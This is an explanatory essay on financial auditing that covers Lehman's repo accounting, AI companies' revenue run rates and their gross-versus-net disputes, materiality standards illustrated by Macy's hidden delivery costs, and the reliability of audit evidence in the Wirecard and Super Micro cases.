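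Ernst & Young defended itself in a letter to clients, saying that the 2007 accounts followed GAAP and showed a highly leveraged company in a risky business, and that Valukas had not challenged the accounting. It also argued that Lehman was not hiding bad assets, because the bonds it had sold were good-quality and liquid. The leverage ratios were in management's discussion, outside the audited statements. Treating the transactions as loans would have raised the simple ratio of assets to equity at the end of November 2007 from 30.7 to 32.4. Ernst & Young reviewed the 2008 quarterly accounts but did not audit them.

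Ernst & Young was right that it gave no opinion on Lehman's leverage ratios. But its opinion did cover the notes to the financial statements, and the assets, debts and equity from which anyone could calculate the 2007 ratio. In the notes, Lehman described its repos as loans and did not mention the ones it had recorded as sales.

In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court accepted that compliance with accounting principles was persuasive, but not necessarily conclusive, evidence that accounts were fair. The argument for relying on these principles is that companies and auditors need a shared standard. If each auditor could reject a permitted treatment because it seemed unfair, investors would find it harder to compare companies.

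In Lehman's case, better notes would have dealt with much of this conflict. Lehman could still have recorded the transactions as sales, but told readers how much it had moved off its balance sheet and when it had to buy the bonds back. Ernst & Young could have pressed for that disclosure without rejecting the accounting treatment. In 2011 the US accounting standard-setter removed the part of the rule that Lehman had relied on.

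### AI companies' revenue run rates

OpenAI and Anthropic became known for revenue figures that no auditor had examined. The usual figure is a run rate, or annualized revenue, which scales revenue from a recent short period up to a year, for example by multiplying one month's revenue by 12. According to Christopher, OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was generating $2 billion a month, which gives a run rate of $24 billion.

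In a fast-growing company, the run rate is much higher than the revenue for the past year. If a company earns $100 million in January and grows by 10% a month, it earns about $285 million in December. Its run rate is then $3.4 billion, although its revenue for the year is $2.1 billion. The method also magnifies anything unusual in the chosen month. A one-off sale of $60 million in December would add $720 million to the run rate. (These figures are illustrative.)

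Anthropic's real figures show the same gap. Its run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accuse Anthropic de gonfler ses revenus de 8 milliards de dollars*, while its revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who mistook the run rate for 2025 revenue would have thought the company had about twice as much revenue as it did.

A run rate is also a poor forecast when growth changes. In early April 2026, Anthropic announced a run rate of $30 billion. It then earned about $28.5 billion in the next six months, so the run rate was far too low as a forecast for the following year. It could just as easily have been too high. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*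 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that many customers could cut or cancel their spending at any time. The press also calls these figures "annual recurring revenue", a term that originally described subscriptions, where customers have at least agreed to pay for a period.

#### Gross and net revenue

Two companies with the same business can report different revenue because of how they record sales through partners. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic can record revenue of $100 and a cost of $20 (gross) or revenue of $80 (net), with the same profit either way.

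Under US GAAP, how much revenue a seller records depends on whether it controls the service before the customer gets it. A seller that does is the "principal" and records the full price, while an "agent", which arranges a sale for someone else, records only its fee. Companies must judge the terms of each contract and can't just pick the more flattering method, but two companies with different contracts can properly reach different answers.

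This became a public dispute in April 2026. Mint's *OpenAI leaked memo slams Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in the memo that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was inflated by roughly $8 billion. Clubic explains that Anthropic counted the cloud companies' fees in its revenue, while OpenAI deducted Microsoft's share from its own. With those fees deducted, Anthropic's run rate would have been about $22 billion, below the $24 billion to $25 billion OpenAI claimed. Anthropic replied that it was the principal and that the cloud companies were only distribution channels.

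Outsiders could not check Dresser's estimate when she wrote the memo, but Anthropic's prospectus later disclosed some of the numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that cloud partners brought in 48% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that the fees it paid to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Fees a year earlier were very small, so deducting all of the 2026 fees would cut the half-year's revenue of $16.3 billion by about 17%. Dresser's $8 billion would have been a cut of 27%. This suggests that the effect was real but smaller than she claimed, though it does not prove her wrong, because the periods differ and the mix of sales may have changed.

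#### What the companies have filed

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement to the SEC in June 2026 and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. SEC rules require a company of its size to include audited annual statements, so an auditor has now given an opinion on its annual revenue figures, including how it accounts for sales through cloud partners. The figures for the first half of 2026 do not have to be audited. The SEC does not vouch for any of these figures, and the cover carries the standard warning that it has not judged the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus.

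The first version of the filing had no full statements for the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argued that 26 days was too little time to prepare them to the required standard, though some people suspected that Anthropic was hiding them. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November and reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Multiplying that by four gives a run rate of about $68 billion, while thezvi puts revenue for the 12 months to September at $35 billion. The original filing left its "Run-Rate Revenue" figure blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and the audit opinion would not have covered that figure even if Anthropic had filled it in.

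Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and now has to file audited accounts every year and reviewed accounts every quarter. In June, OpenAI said that it had also submitted a confidential S-1, but that it had not decided when to go public and that it "may be a while" (Engadget, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). A confidential submission lets SEC staff examine a company's accounts before investors can. OpenAI does not appear to have filed publicly since then.

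Meanwhile, investors have had to rely on press reports of OpenAI's revenue. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put its annualized revenue at $50 billion, about $20 billion below earlier reports. AI stocks fell on the news, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). Published accounts would have given investors an audited figure to compare with these reports, though they would not have settled which annualized figure was right.

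## How large an error an audit tolerates

An auditor can give a clean opinion on accounts that it knows contain errors, as long as the errors are not material.

### What "material" means

The US definition of materiality comes from a dispute over a shareholder vote. In 1969 TSC Industries asked its shareholders to approve the sale of its assets to National Industries, which already owned about a third of TSC. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the documents sent before the vote omitted facts about National's influence over TSC. An appeals court agreed with Northway, counting a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important.

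The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). It required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would have found the omitted fact important when voting, meaning that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Northway did not have to show that anyone would have voted differently. The Court worried that if the standard were too low, companies afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivial information.

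"Total mix" means that whether an omission matters depends on what investors already know. If a company has announced that it will close its largest factory, leaving the closure out of one more document changes little, but if nobody outside the company knows about it, the omission could change what investors think the shares are worth.

The PCAOB uses the Court's test in its auditing standards. Under ISA 320, the international standard on materiality, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions that users make based on the accounts. That wording sounds slightly broader than the American test, but neither sets a numerical threshold. Under both, auditors have to judge what would matter to readers, and they usually do so without consulting them.

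### Turning the definition into numbers

The reasonable-investor standard doesn't give auditors a number to plan tests around, so they set thresholds in money. As an illustration, suppose a company earns $400 million before tax. The percentages below are common ones.

| Threshold | Calculation | Amount | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 5% of pre-tax profit | $20 million | Judging whether the statements as a whole are materially wrong |
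| Performance materiality | 75% of overall materiality | $15 million | Deciding how much to test |
| Trivial threshold | 5% of overall materiality | $1 million | Deciding which errors to ignore |

Performance materiality is lower than overall materiality because errors add up and auditors miss some of them. If the auditor designed every test to catch only errors of $20 million or more, it could easily miss a $12 million overstatement of what customers owe and an $11 million overstatement of inventory, which together would overstate profit by $23 million. Designing the tests to catch errors of $15 million or more makes this less likely, though it could still happen.

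According to Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors, most audit files use 75%, partly for good reasons and partly out of habit. At 50%, the auditor would have to take larger samples and cover more locations. A report on materiality by the CEAOB (2022), the committee through which European audit regulators cooperate, recommends a larger reduction in the first year with a new client, when the auditor knows less about where the company tends to make mistakes.

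The choice of performance materiality directly affects how much work the auditor must do. Suppose customers owe the company $1.5 billion, of which $15 million is 1%. The auditor picks individual dollars at random and checks the invoice each one belongs to, so larger invoices are more likely to be checked. If 299 picks reveal no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that false amounts total less than $15 million. With performance materiality at 50%, or $10 million, the auditor would need 448 picks. It would need fewer if it could also rely on the company's controls.

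The auditor lists the errors it finds above the trivial threshold and asks management to correct them. If management refuses, the auditor has to decide whether the remaining errors are material, individually or together. For example, two errors of $7 million and $4 million that both overstate profit add up to $11 million, and the auditor could still give a clean opinion. The auditor can leave errors below $1 million off the list, unless something about them is suspicious, because even a large number of them would not matter.

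A percentage of profit works badly when profit is close to zero. If the same company's profit fell to $40 million the next year, 5% would be only $2 million, although the business might be as large as before. The auditor might use revenue or average profit instead.

The figure an auditor bases the error threshold on can matter more than the percentage applied to it. A bank with $200 billion of assets might earn $2 billion before tax. A threshold of 0.5% of its assets would be $1 billion, or half its annual pre-tax profit. The CEAOB asks auditors to reconsider using total assets for banks and insurers, and to pay more attention to the measures that readers of the accounts follow.

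### Disclosure in the United Kingdom and the United States

The auditor of a listed company in the United Kingdom has to state overall materiality in its report and explain how it chose the figure. The auditor also gives performance materiality. A shareholder can compare both figures with last year's and ask about any change.

Dutch auditors also disclose materiality, but the PCAOB and the international standard-setter decided not to require it, as Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) explain. They note that investors in one survey wanted more disclosure, and that the UK regulator expected disclosure to show how materiality affects the audit. Some commenters on the PCAOB's plans objected.

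An experiment that Christensen and colleagues first reported in *The Effect of Materiality Disclosures on Investors' Decision Making* (2018) suggests that investors do not understand materiality disclosures well. A reader who sees a threshold of £20 million might mistakenly think that every figure in the accounts could be wrong by that much, or that the auditor has ruled out any larger error. This confusion is a reason to explain the threshold better, but a weak reason to hide it from investors who do understand it.

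### Why a percentage is not enough

In the late 1990s, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors within a percentage limit and then defended them as too small to matter. According to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, he asked the SEC's staff for guidance. The staff issued *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99) in 1999. It is the staff's interpretation, not a Commission rule, but companies still cite it when they explain why an error was immaterial.

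The bulletin starts with a company that has overstated its profit by 4%, or two cents a share. Management and the auditor decide that the error is immaterial because it is below 5%. The staff accepted 5% as a first step, but wrote that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

Suppose the company with a $400 million pre-tax profit pays tax at 25% and has 300 million shares. It reports earnings of $1.00 a share, which is what analysts forecast. If pre-tax profit is overstated by $4 million, the correct figure is 99 cents. The error is a fifth of overall materiality, but it hides a missed forecast, and investors may well care more about the miss than about 1% of the company's profit.

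The SEC staff gave other examples of small errors that may be material:

- An error can turn a loss into a profit, or hide a change in the trend of earnings.
- It can keep the company within the terms of a loan. If a bank can demand its money back once debts exceed three times earnings, an error that moves the ratio from 3.01 to 2.99 matters a great deal to the bank.
- It can raise managers' pay, for example by helping them reach a bonus target.
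- It can conceal an illegal transaction. A $50,000 bribe would hardly affect a large company's profit, but it could lead to prosecution and would give investors a reason to distrust management.

The size of error an audit tolerates also depends on which figure is wrong. A $4 million error in a cash balance is more serious than the same error in the estimated cost of a lawsuit, because a company can measure its cash precisely. An error in a small division's figures may be material if management has told investors that the division is important to the company's future.

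Companies cannot excuse a material error by pointing to another that cancels it out. If a company overstates both its sales and its expenses by $100 million, its profit figure is correct, but investors would think it sold more than it did. The staff also warned that small errors can build up over several years.

The SEC staff thought intent could be strong evidence that an error was material, since managers who adjust profit by a small amount presumably expect investors to notice the difference. But the staff did not treat every deliberate error as material. Even an immaterial deliberate error can be illegal, because US law requires public companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail". An auditor who finds such a violation generally has to make sure the audit committee knows about it.

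SAB 99 is most useful once someone has found an error. An auditor that designs its tests to catch errors of $15 million will often miss one of $4 million, even if it would matter to investors. The auditor can set a lower threshold for particular items, such as payments to directors, and look harder at sales recorded just before the year-end if the company has barely met its forecast. But it would be very expensive to test every account closely enough to find any error that might matter.

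### The thresholds auditors choose

US auditors do not publish their thresholds, so researchers used to estimate them from indirect evidence, such as firms' policy manuals and the errors that companies later corrected. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) used the actual thresholds, which the eight largest accounting firms had given to the PCAOB for its inspections between 2005 and 2015. The sample covered 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 companies.

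The most common threshold was 5% of pre-tax profit, but many auditors used other measures of the company's size, adjusted the measures differently or applied other percentages. Profit, revenue and assets together explained about 90% of the variation in the thresholds' dollar amounts, and their relative importance depended on circumstances such as how well the company was doing. The companies differed so much in size that this figure would be high even if two auditors would choose quite different thresholds for the same company.

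To compare audits of different companies, Choudhary and colleagues estimated a normal range of thresholds for each company and looked at where the auditor's threshold fell within it. If the normal range was $10 million to $30 million, for example, a threshold of $28 million would count as loose. Auditors with looser thresholds worked fewer hours, charged lower fees and proposed smaller corrections to the accounts. Companies whose auditors set extremely loose thresholds were more likely to have to restate their accounts later.

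The later restatements suggest that, at least at the loose end of the range, some corrections were smaller because auditors left mistakes in the accounts, rather than because the companies had made fewer. But the loose thresholds may not have caused the restatements. An auditor under pressure to keep its fee low might set a loose threshold and also do careless work, and either could lead to a restatement. The PCAOB also chose audits to inspect partly because they looked risky, so other audits may differ. Choudhary and colleagues tested for this selection bias and found little reason for concern, but they could not rule it out.

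### Macy's hidden delivery costs

SAB 99 mainly concerns small errors that turn out to be material, but Macy's, the US department store chain, had to decide whether a fairly large error could be immaterial.

In November 2024 Macy's announced that an employee had hidden between $132 million and $154 million of delivery expenses, according to Michigan Public's *Macy's says an employee hid as much as $154 million in expenses* (2024). A retailer often owes money for deliveries before the bills arrive, so at the end of each period it records an estimate of what it owes, called an accrual. The employee, who was responsible for small-package accounting, made false accrual entries that kept the reported costs too low. Retail Dive reports that the finance chief, Adrian Mitchell, described this as an attempt to cover up an initial error, not as theft.

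Macy's reported the results of its investigation in December. According to the Macy's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing for important company news, the employee hid about $151 million between the fourth quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2024 and falsified documents to support the entries. The company cited SAB 99 and concluded that the error was not material to any year or quarter. It argued that the error had not affected sales, profitability trends, cash flows, supplier payments or compliance with its debt terms.

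How large the error looks depends on what it is compared with.

| Period | Hidden costs | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 to late 2024 | $151 million | Delivery costs of about $4.4 billion | 3.5% |
| Fiscal 2021 | $15 million | Reported pre-tax profit of $1,866 million | 0.8% |
| Fiscal 2022 | $41 million | Reported pre-tax profit of $1,518 million | 2.7% |
| Fiscal 2023 | About $61 million after tax | Reported net profit of $105 million | About 58% |

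The after-tax figure for 2023 is an estimate. It is based on CFO Dive's report that the error raised that year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) by just over $81 million, and it assumes the same tax rate as on the 2022 correction.

Macy's conclusion is easy to defend for 2021 and 2022 but much harder to defend for 2023, when the error made up more than half of reported net profit. The company's best argument is that profit was unusually low that year because it had written down the value of many stores. An auditor might reasonably leave out such write-downs when choosing a benchmark, and the $81 million error was less than 0.5% of annual sales. But the net profit figure that investors saw included the write-downs.

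The error also affected pay, one of the factors on the SEC staff's list. Executives' cash bonuses for 2023 depended partly on adjusted EBITDA. CFO Dive reports that the correction reduced the payout from 60.47% to 51.59% of target, and that the company set out to recover $609,613. That is a small sum for Macy's, and there is no sign that the employee was trying to raise anyone's bonus. But the effect on bonuses weakens the argument that the error had no important consequences.

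Outside opinions were mixed on whether the error was material. David Swartz, an analyst at Morningstar, told clients that it was immaterial because annual operating expenses exceeded $8 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Art of Procurement's *Supply Misfortune on 34th Street*, an industry blog post, pointed out that the hidden costs exceeded the latest year's net profit of $105 million. This comparison overstates the problem because it sets three years of costs against one year of profit, but the costs hidden in 2023 alone were still large relative to that year's profit.

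Macy's shares fell 11% when the market opened after the announcement, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Macy's Shares Fall After Profit Hit by Accounting Error* (2024). The company had also cut its profit forecast, so the fall does not show how investors reacted to the error alone. The forecast cut was connected to the error, since Macy's attributed 21 cents of the 35-cent drop in the per-share midpoint to delivery costs it had not previously included. SEC staff accept that market reaction can be relevant to materiality but consider it too blunt a test to use alone.

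Macy's reached a more severe conclusion about its controls. It reported a material weakness because its controls over delivery expenses were not designed to stop an employee from getting around them. Its audit committee decided that investors should no longer rely on KPMG's opinion that controls were effective on 3 February 2024, but did not withdraw KPMG's opinion on the financial statements. Macy's published corrected figures for the earlier years but did not amend the original reports, according to its *Quarterly Results* page.

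An immaterial error can reveal a material weakness because the test is how large an error the controls could have missed. One employee hid $151 million over almost three years, and nothing in the controls would have stopped the employee from hiding more.

### Do thresholds show insiders how much they can hide?

A dishonest manager could use the auditor's threshold to decide how much to steal or misreport. Keeping the threshold secret protects against this only a little, because anyone can calculate 5% of last year's profit. The manager might also have seen which errors the auditor ignored in previous years.

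Auditors can still catch errors below the threshold. In the earlier example, the auditor picked 299 dollars from the $1.5 billion that customers owed. If $7.5 million of that total was false, half the performance materiality, the chance of picking at least one false dollar would be 78%. For $1.5 million, it would be 26%. The auditor might not recognize a forged invoice in the sample, but the manager could not count on the invoice being left out. The PCAOB also requires auditors to vary their procedures unpredictably, for instance by visiting a warehouse they have never visited or testing an account they usually leave alone.

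Lower thresholds would catch more mistakes, but audits would cost more. In the same example, the auditor would need about 3,000 picks instead of 299 to reduce the limit from $15 million to $1.5 million. Shareholders would pay for this every year, mostly to find mistakes that would not have changed their decisions. Choudhary and colleagues' finding that looser thresholds go with fewer hours and lower fees suggests that stricter thresholds do cost more.

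The cost argument is convincing for ordinary mistakes but less so for fraud, because someone who gets away with a small fraud may go on to commit a larger one. Unpredictable tests are therefore probably a better defence against fraud than a lower threshold for every account. At Macy's, a larger sample of recorded delivery costs might not have helped, because the employee had left costs out. To find those, an auditor would have to start from evidence outside the expense account, such as bills that arrived after the year-end or the delivery companies' own records.

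## Audit evidence and the word of management

An auditor who checks hundreds of invoices learns little if the person who forged them also supplied the supporting documents. The source of evidence therefore matters as well as the amount, and much of the evidence comes from the managers whose accounts the auditor is checking.

### How auditors rank evidence

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor needs enough relevant and reliable evidence. The standard gives general rules for judging reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is better than evidence only from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that arrives through someone else. Originals are better than copies. A company's own records are more reliable when its controls over them work.

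Applied to a company that claims to have $50 million in a bank account, these rules give a rough ranking, from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The auditor looks at the account on the bank's own system | It shows the balance only at that moment |
| The bank confirms the balance directly to the auditor | The person replying may be careless or dishonest |
| The company hands over a bank statement | The company could have altered it |
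| The company shows its own cash records | The company wrote them |
| The finance chief says the money is there | There is nothing to check |

The order can change with the circumstances. An auditor who watches an inventory count sees the goods, but employees may count more carefully because the auditor is there. The count also doesn't show whether the company owns the goods or could sell them for what it paid. A customer who signs a confirmation without reading it gives worse evidence than a company with well-kept records.

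Auditors can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. Suppose a company has invented a bank balance, and any one document has, say, a 10% chance of wrongly supporting it. If three unconnected people each produced one document, the chance that all three documents would support the balance is 0.1%. If one person forged all three, the chance could be close to 10%, because anyone who can forge one convincingly can probably forge the others.

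When two pieces of evidence conflict, the auditor has to do enough extra work to resolve the conflict and consider any effect it has on the rest of the audit.

### Confirmation by outsiders

A confirmation is a written reply that an outside party sends directly to the auditor. To confirm a bank balance, the auditor chooses the account, finds the bank's contact details independently, sends the request and receives the reply. The company usually has to authorize the bank to answer, but it shouldn't handle the messages, because someone in its finance department could forge the reply.

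The auditor also has to ask a party that knows the answer. A customer can confirm that it owes $2 million but may not know whether it will be able to pay. A warehouse can confirm how many crates it is storing without knowing what is inside them. If the outsider adds a disclaimer, for example that it takes no responsibility for the figures, the auditor must consider how far the reply can still be relied on.

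### The representation letter

Near the end of an audit, management signs a representation letter, which the PCAOB requires under AS 2805 in every audit of financial statements. The chief executive and the chief financial officer normally sign it. They make its representations as of the date of the auditor's report, and the letter covers every year in that report, even years before they joined the company.

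In the PCAOB's model letter, management confirms, among other things, that:

- the accounts follow GAAP, and management is responsible for them
- the auditor has received all the financial records and the minutes of board meetings
- there are no material unrecorded transactions and no undisclosed side agreements
- management knows of no fraud by managers or by employees with important roles in internal control, however small
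- management knows of no fraud allegations from employees, regulators, short sellers or others
- any errors left in the accounts are immaterial.

The signers vouch for all this only "to the best of our knowledge and belief". They should change any statement that isn't true, for example by adding "except for the allegation" that the board discussed at a particular meeting.

The PCAOB treats management's representation letter as evidence but does not let auditors substitute it for other tests. A chief executive who had invented sales would presumably sign much the same letter as an honest one, so a signature should barely change the auditor's estimate of the chance of fraud.

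The letter is more useful against misunderstandings and omissions. An honest finance chief who reads the sentence about side agreements may remember one that nobody mentioned to the auditor. A written statement also makes it harder for executives to claim later that the auditor never asked.

Management's refusal to sign the representation letter is more informative than its signature. Under AS 2805, the auditor then cannot give an unqualified opinion and would ordinarily disclaim an opinion or resign, though in some cases a qualified opinion is enough. ISA 580, the international standard, is stricter. It requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion if management won't confirm that it has met its responsibility for the accounts and given the auditor all the relevant information, or if the auditor doubts management's integrity so much that the letter would be unreliable.

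Sometimes other evidence contradicts what management has confirmed in a signed statement. The auditor then has to investigate and decide whether they can still believe management on other matters. If executives lied about a loan to a director, for example, their assurance that there are no hidden debts is also less credible.

A signed assurance also doesn't replace a test the auditor was unable to do. If a company won't let its auditor write to a bank that holds a material balance, and the auditor has no other way to check the balance, the auditor must qualify or disclaim its opinion, even if every director signs a statement that the money is there. Outside evaluators of AI models have a similar problem when a developer assures them of something they cannot test.

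### Where management's word matters most

On some subjects, such as what management intends to do, auditors have little evidence except what management tells them. Silicon Valley Bank could record its bonds at cost only if it intended, and was able, to hold them until they matured. The PCAOB's sample wording for representation letters includes a sentence confirming both the intent and the ability. An auditor can check a stated plan against budgets, board minutes and the company's past actions, and can test whether the company can afford it, but executives may still change their minds or may never have meant what they said.

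Completeness is also hard to verify. An auditor can ask for the papers behind a recorded debt, but not for those behind a debt the auditor doesn't know about. Suppose a manufacturer ships $10 million of equipment to a distributor in December and privately promises to take back whatever the distributor can't sell. The order, delivery note and invoice are genuine, but the promise may mean the company should not have recorded the sale yet. The auditor can ask the distributor to confirm the terms as well as the amount, and can look for returns in January. If the distributor has agreed to keep quiet, the auditor may not find out in time.

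Auditors also depend on management to identify related parties, meaning people and companies with close ties to the business or its managers. A company might buy land at twice its value from a firm that secretly belongs to the chief executive's brother-in-law. The auditor can search company registers, but the owner's name may not appear there. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to get a written statement from management that it knows of no related-party dealings that the company has not properly accounted for and disclosed. Auditors must get this statement even when their own tests have found nothing wrong.

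### Override, collusion and convincing documents

Most controls restrict junior employees better than they restrict the people in charge. A clerk may be unable to record a sale without a delivery note, but a finance chief can tell the clerk's boss to enter the sale by hand on the last day of the quarter. Auditors call this management override. AS 2401, the PCAOB's standard on fraud, requires them to examine accounting entries for signs of it, check management's estimates for bias and assess whether significant unusual transactions have a business purpose.

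Collusion gets around controls that require two people to agree, because both are in on the fraud. It can also defeat a confirmation if the outsider who replies is part of the scheme.

Ordinary tests compare one document with another, so a fraud can pass if the documents all agree, even when none of them is forged. Suppose a company lends $10 million to a friendly firm. That firm passes the money to a supposed customer, which uses it to pay the company for software it never wanted. The contract has real signatures and the payment appears on a real bank statement, so checking for forgeries would find nothing wrong. To detect the fraud, the auditor would have to ask where the customer got the money and why it bought the software.

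### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German card payment processor, collapsed in June 2020. It had admitted that half of its stated revenue and €1.9 billion of cash supposedly held in escrow accounts in Asia did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). Ernst & Young (EY) had given the company clean opinions for years.

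Much of the supposed revenue came from three partner firms. Wirecard said it referred merchants to these partners, which processed the merchants' card payments. It recorded the merchants' fees as revenue and the partners' commissions as a cost. It had also agreed to cover the partners' losses, for example when shoppers reversed payments, and said it kept cash in escrow accounts as security. A trustee managed the accounts. Most of what the partners supposedly owed Wirecard therefore went to the trustee and never reached Wirecard's own bank accounts.

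After the *Financial Times* questioned this business, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) traced €85 million of partners' payments between 2016 and 2018 to accounts at Wirecard's own bank. The only evidence for about €1 billion more was letters from the trustee confirming its balances.

Wirecard took the escrow balance from the trustee's quarterly letter and adjusted its books to match in a single entry, rather than tracking individual payments into the accounts. KPMG found no difference between the amounts in Wirecard's books and the balances the trustee had confirmed to EY. The match was weak evidence that the money existed, because both sets of figures came from the trustee.

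The trustee's letters were weaker evidence than they seemed. They came from an outsider and went to the auditor, but Wirecard had chosen the trustee, and KPMG received no evidence that anyone had checked whether it was reliable. The bank that supposedly held the money was better placed to confirm the balance, but the *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that EY had not asked that bank for account information for more than three years.

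#### What KPMG could not verify

KPMG asked for the bank's statements and confirmations for 2016 to 2018 and received neither. The explanation was that the trustee had ended its contract in late 2019 and no longer answered requests. KPMG also did not receive the partners' contracts with merchants, the transaction data for those years, or the real names behind 34 customer labels that the *Financial Times* had questioned. Nearly all the documents it did receive were electronic copies, which it could not authenticate. It asked Wirecard's management for a final representation letter but had not received one when it finished.

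KPMG did receive more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and their totals differed from the partners' statements by at most 0.017%. KPMG had not finished this work and drew no conclusion from it about other periods. The records came from Wirecard's platform and the statements from its partners, so a close match would mean little if Wirecard and its partners had agreed on the figures beforehand. KPMG still planned to compare the statements with payments into the escrow accounts and to ask merchants to confirm some of the transactions.

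By then, the money had supposedly moved to two other banks under a new trustee. The account statements that KPMG saw in February and March 2020 named the new trustee but not Wirecard. On 4 March, a branch employee at one bank told KPMG that the bank was holding the money for Wirecard. EY later passed on scans of confirmations from both banks, dated 16 and 17 March, which named Wirecard companies as the owners. KPMG wanted direct replies from the departments that normally handle such requests, but these had not arrived, which it attributed to the pandemic. It therefore reached no conclusion on whether the scans were reliable.

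KPMG concluded that it could not say whether the partner revenue existed. ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed 'context' ahead of accounts scandal* recounts that EY saw a draft the day before publication and warned Wirecard that, going by the draft, KPMG had been unable to account for about half the company's revenue and all its operating profit.

Wirecard's summary for investors, *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), was very different. It claimed that the partner revenue for 2016 to 2018 had "been verified" by the standards of an annual audit. KPMG had written that a forensic investigation sometimes demands stronger evidence than an audit does, but it had also written that it was giving no assurance on the accounts.

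#### The banks' answers

EY still had to decide whether to sign Wirecard's 2019 accounts. In mid-June 2020, two Philippine banks told EY that the documents showing Wirecard's money were not genuine. On 18 June, Wirecard disclosed that its auditor could not obtain sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion, as BTW Media recounts. This was about a quarter of its total assets. Both banks said Wirecard was not their client, and the Philippine central bank said the money had never entered the country's financial system. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

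The Irish Times reports that Wirecard's former head of accounting later admitted forging documents for KPMG's investigation, though he denied taking part in the wider fraud. The documents concerned a €50 million payment that Wirecard had received in 2018, supposedly from one of the escrow accounts. A bank statement would have shown an auditor that the €50 million had arrived, but not where it came from.

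EY argued that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving people at several institutions, and that even a very thorough audit may not uncover such collusion. This is a fair defence of anyone misled by the bank documents in early 2020, since an employee at one bank had told KPMG the same story in person. It is a weaker defence of the earlier audits, because a quarter of the company's assets was held in a handful of very large balances, which an auditor can check one by one instead of sampling. The first bank might have refused to answer EY because the account belonged to the trustee, but a refusal would have been a reason not to accept the balance.

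The German audit regulator, APAS, concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other "public-interest" clients. It also fined five individual auditors. APAS evidently did not think that collusion excused the audits, though it may explain why the fraud was hard to see.

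### Super Micro Computer

EY quit as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, because it no longer trusted what it was told, although no one had shown that the accounts were wrong. According to Wccftech, EY took on the client in March 2023 and resigned in October 2024, during the audit of the year to 30 June 2024.

EY had raised concerns in July 2024 about governance, transparency and internal control, and the board had set up a special committee to investigate. ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits* reports that information from this review made EY question the company's commitment to "integrity and ethical values". EY also questioned whether the board could oversee the company independently of the chief executive.

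EY wrote in its resignation letter that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management" (quoted in Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro*). EY therefore also rejected assurances from the audit committee, the directors it would normally turn to if it doubted management.

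Super Micro disagreed with EY's decision to resign. *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review* (Bloomberg Tax, 2024) reports that the company did not expect to restate any accounts, though its special committee had not finished its review. Investors had some reason to be wary. Capital Brief notes that in 2020 the company paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation into its accounting, without admitting or denying the allegations.

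In December 2024 the special committee reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board, and that the facts it had examined did not support EY's conclusions. But it recommended hiring a new chief financial officer. In February 2025 the new auditor, BDO USA, gave a clean opinion on the accounts for the year to June 2024, and Super Micro did not restate its earlier accounts. BDO also gave an adverse opinion on the company's internal control.

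One reading is that EY overreacted. A second firm knew about the resignation, had every reason to be careful, and still found the accounts fair in all material respects. On this view, shareholders saw the share price fall by about a third over concerns that did not lead to any published accounts being corrected. The clean opinion is good evidence for the narrower point that the 2024 figures were not materially wrong.

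Another reading is that EY was right to leave, whatever the figures turned out to be. In the parts of the letter that became public, EY objected to the people giving it information and did not identify a wrong number. Unreliable managers can still produce correct accounts. BDO's adverse opinion also supports EY's earlier concern about internal control. BDO started with the special committee's finished investigation, which EY did not have. Skeptics of that investigation can point out that the committee was appointed by the board whose independence EY had questioned, although outside lawyers and forensic accountants did much of the work.

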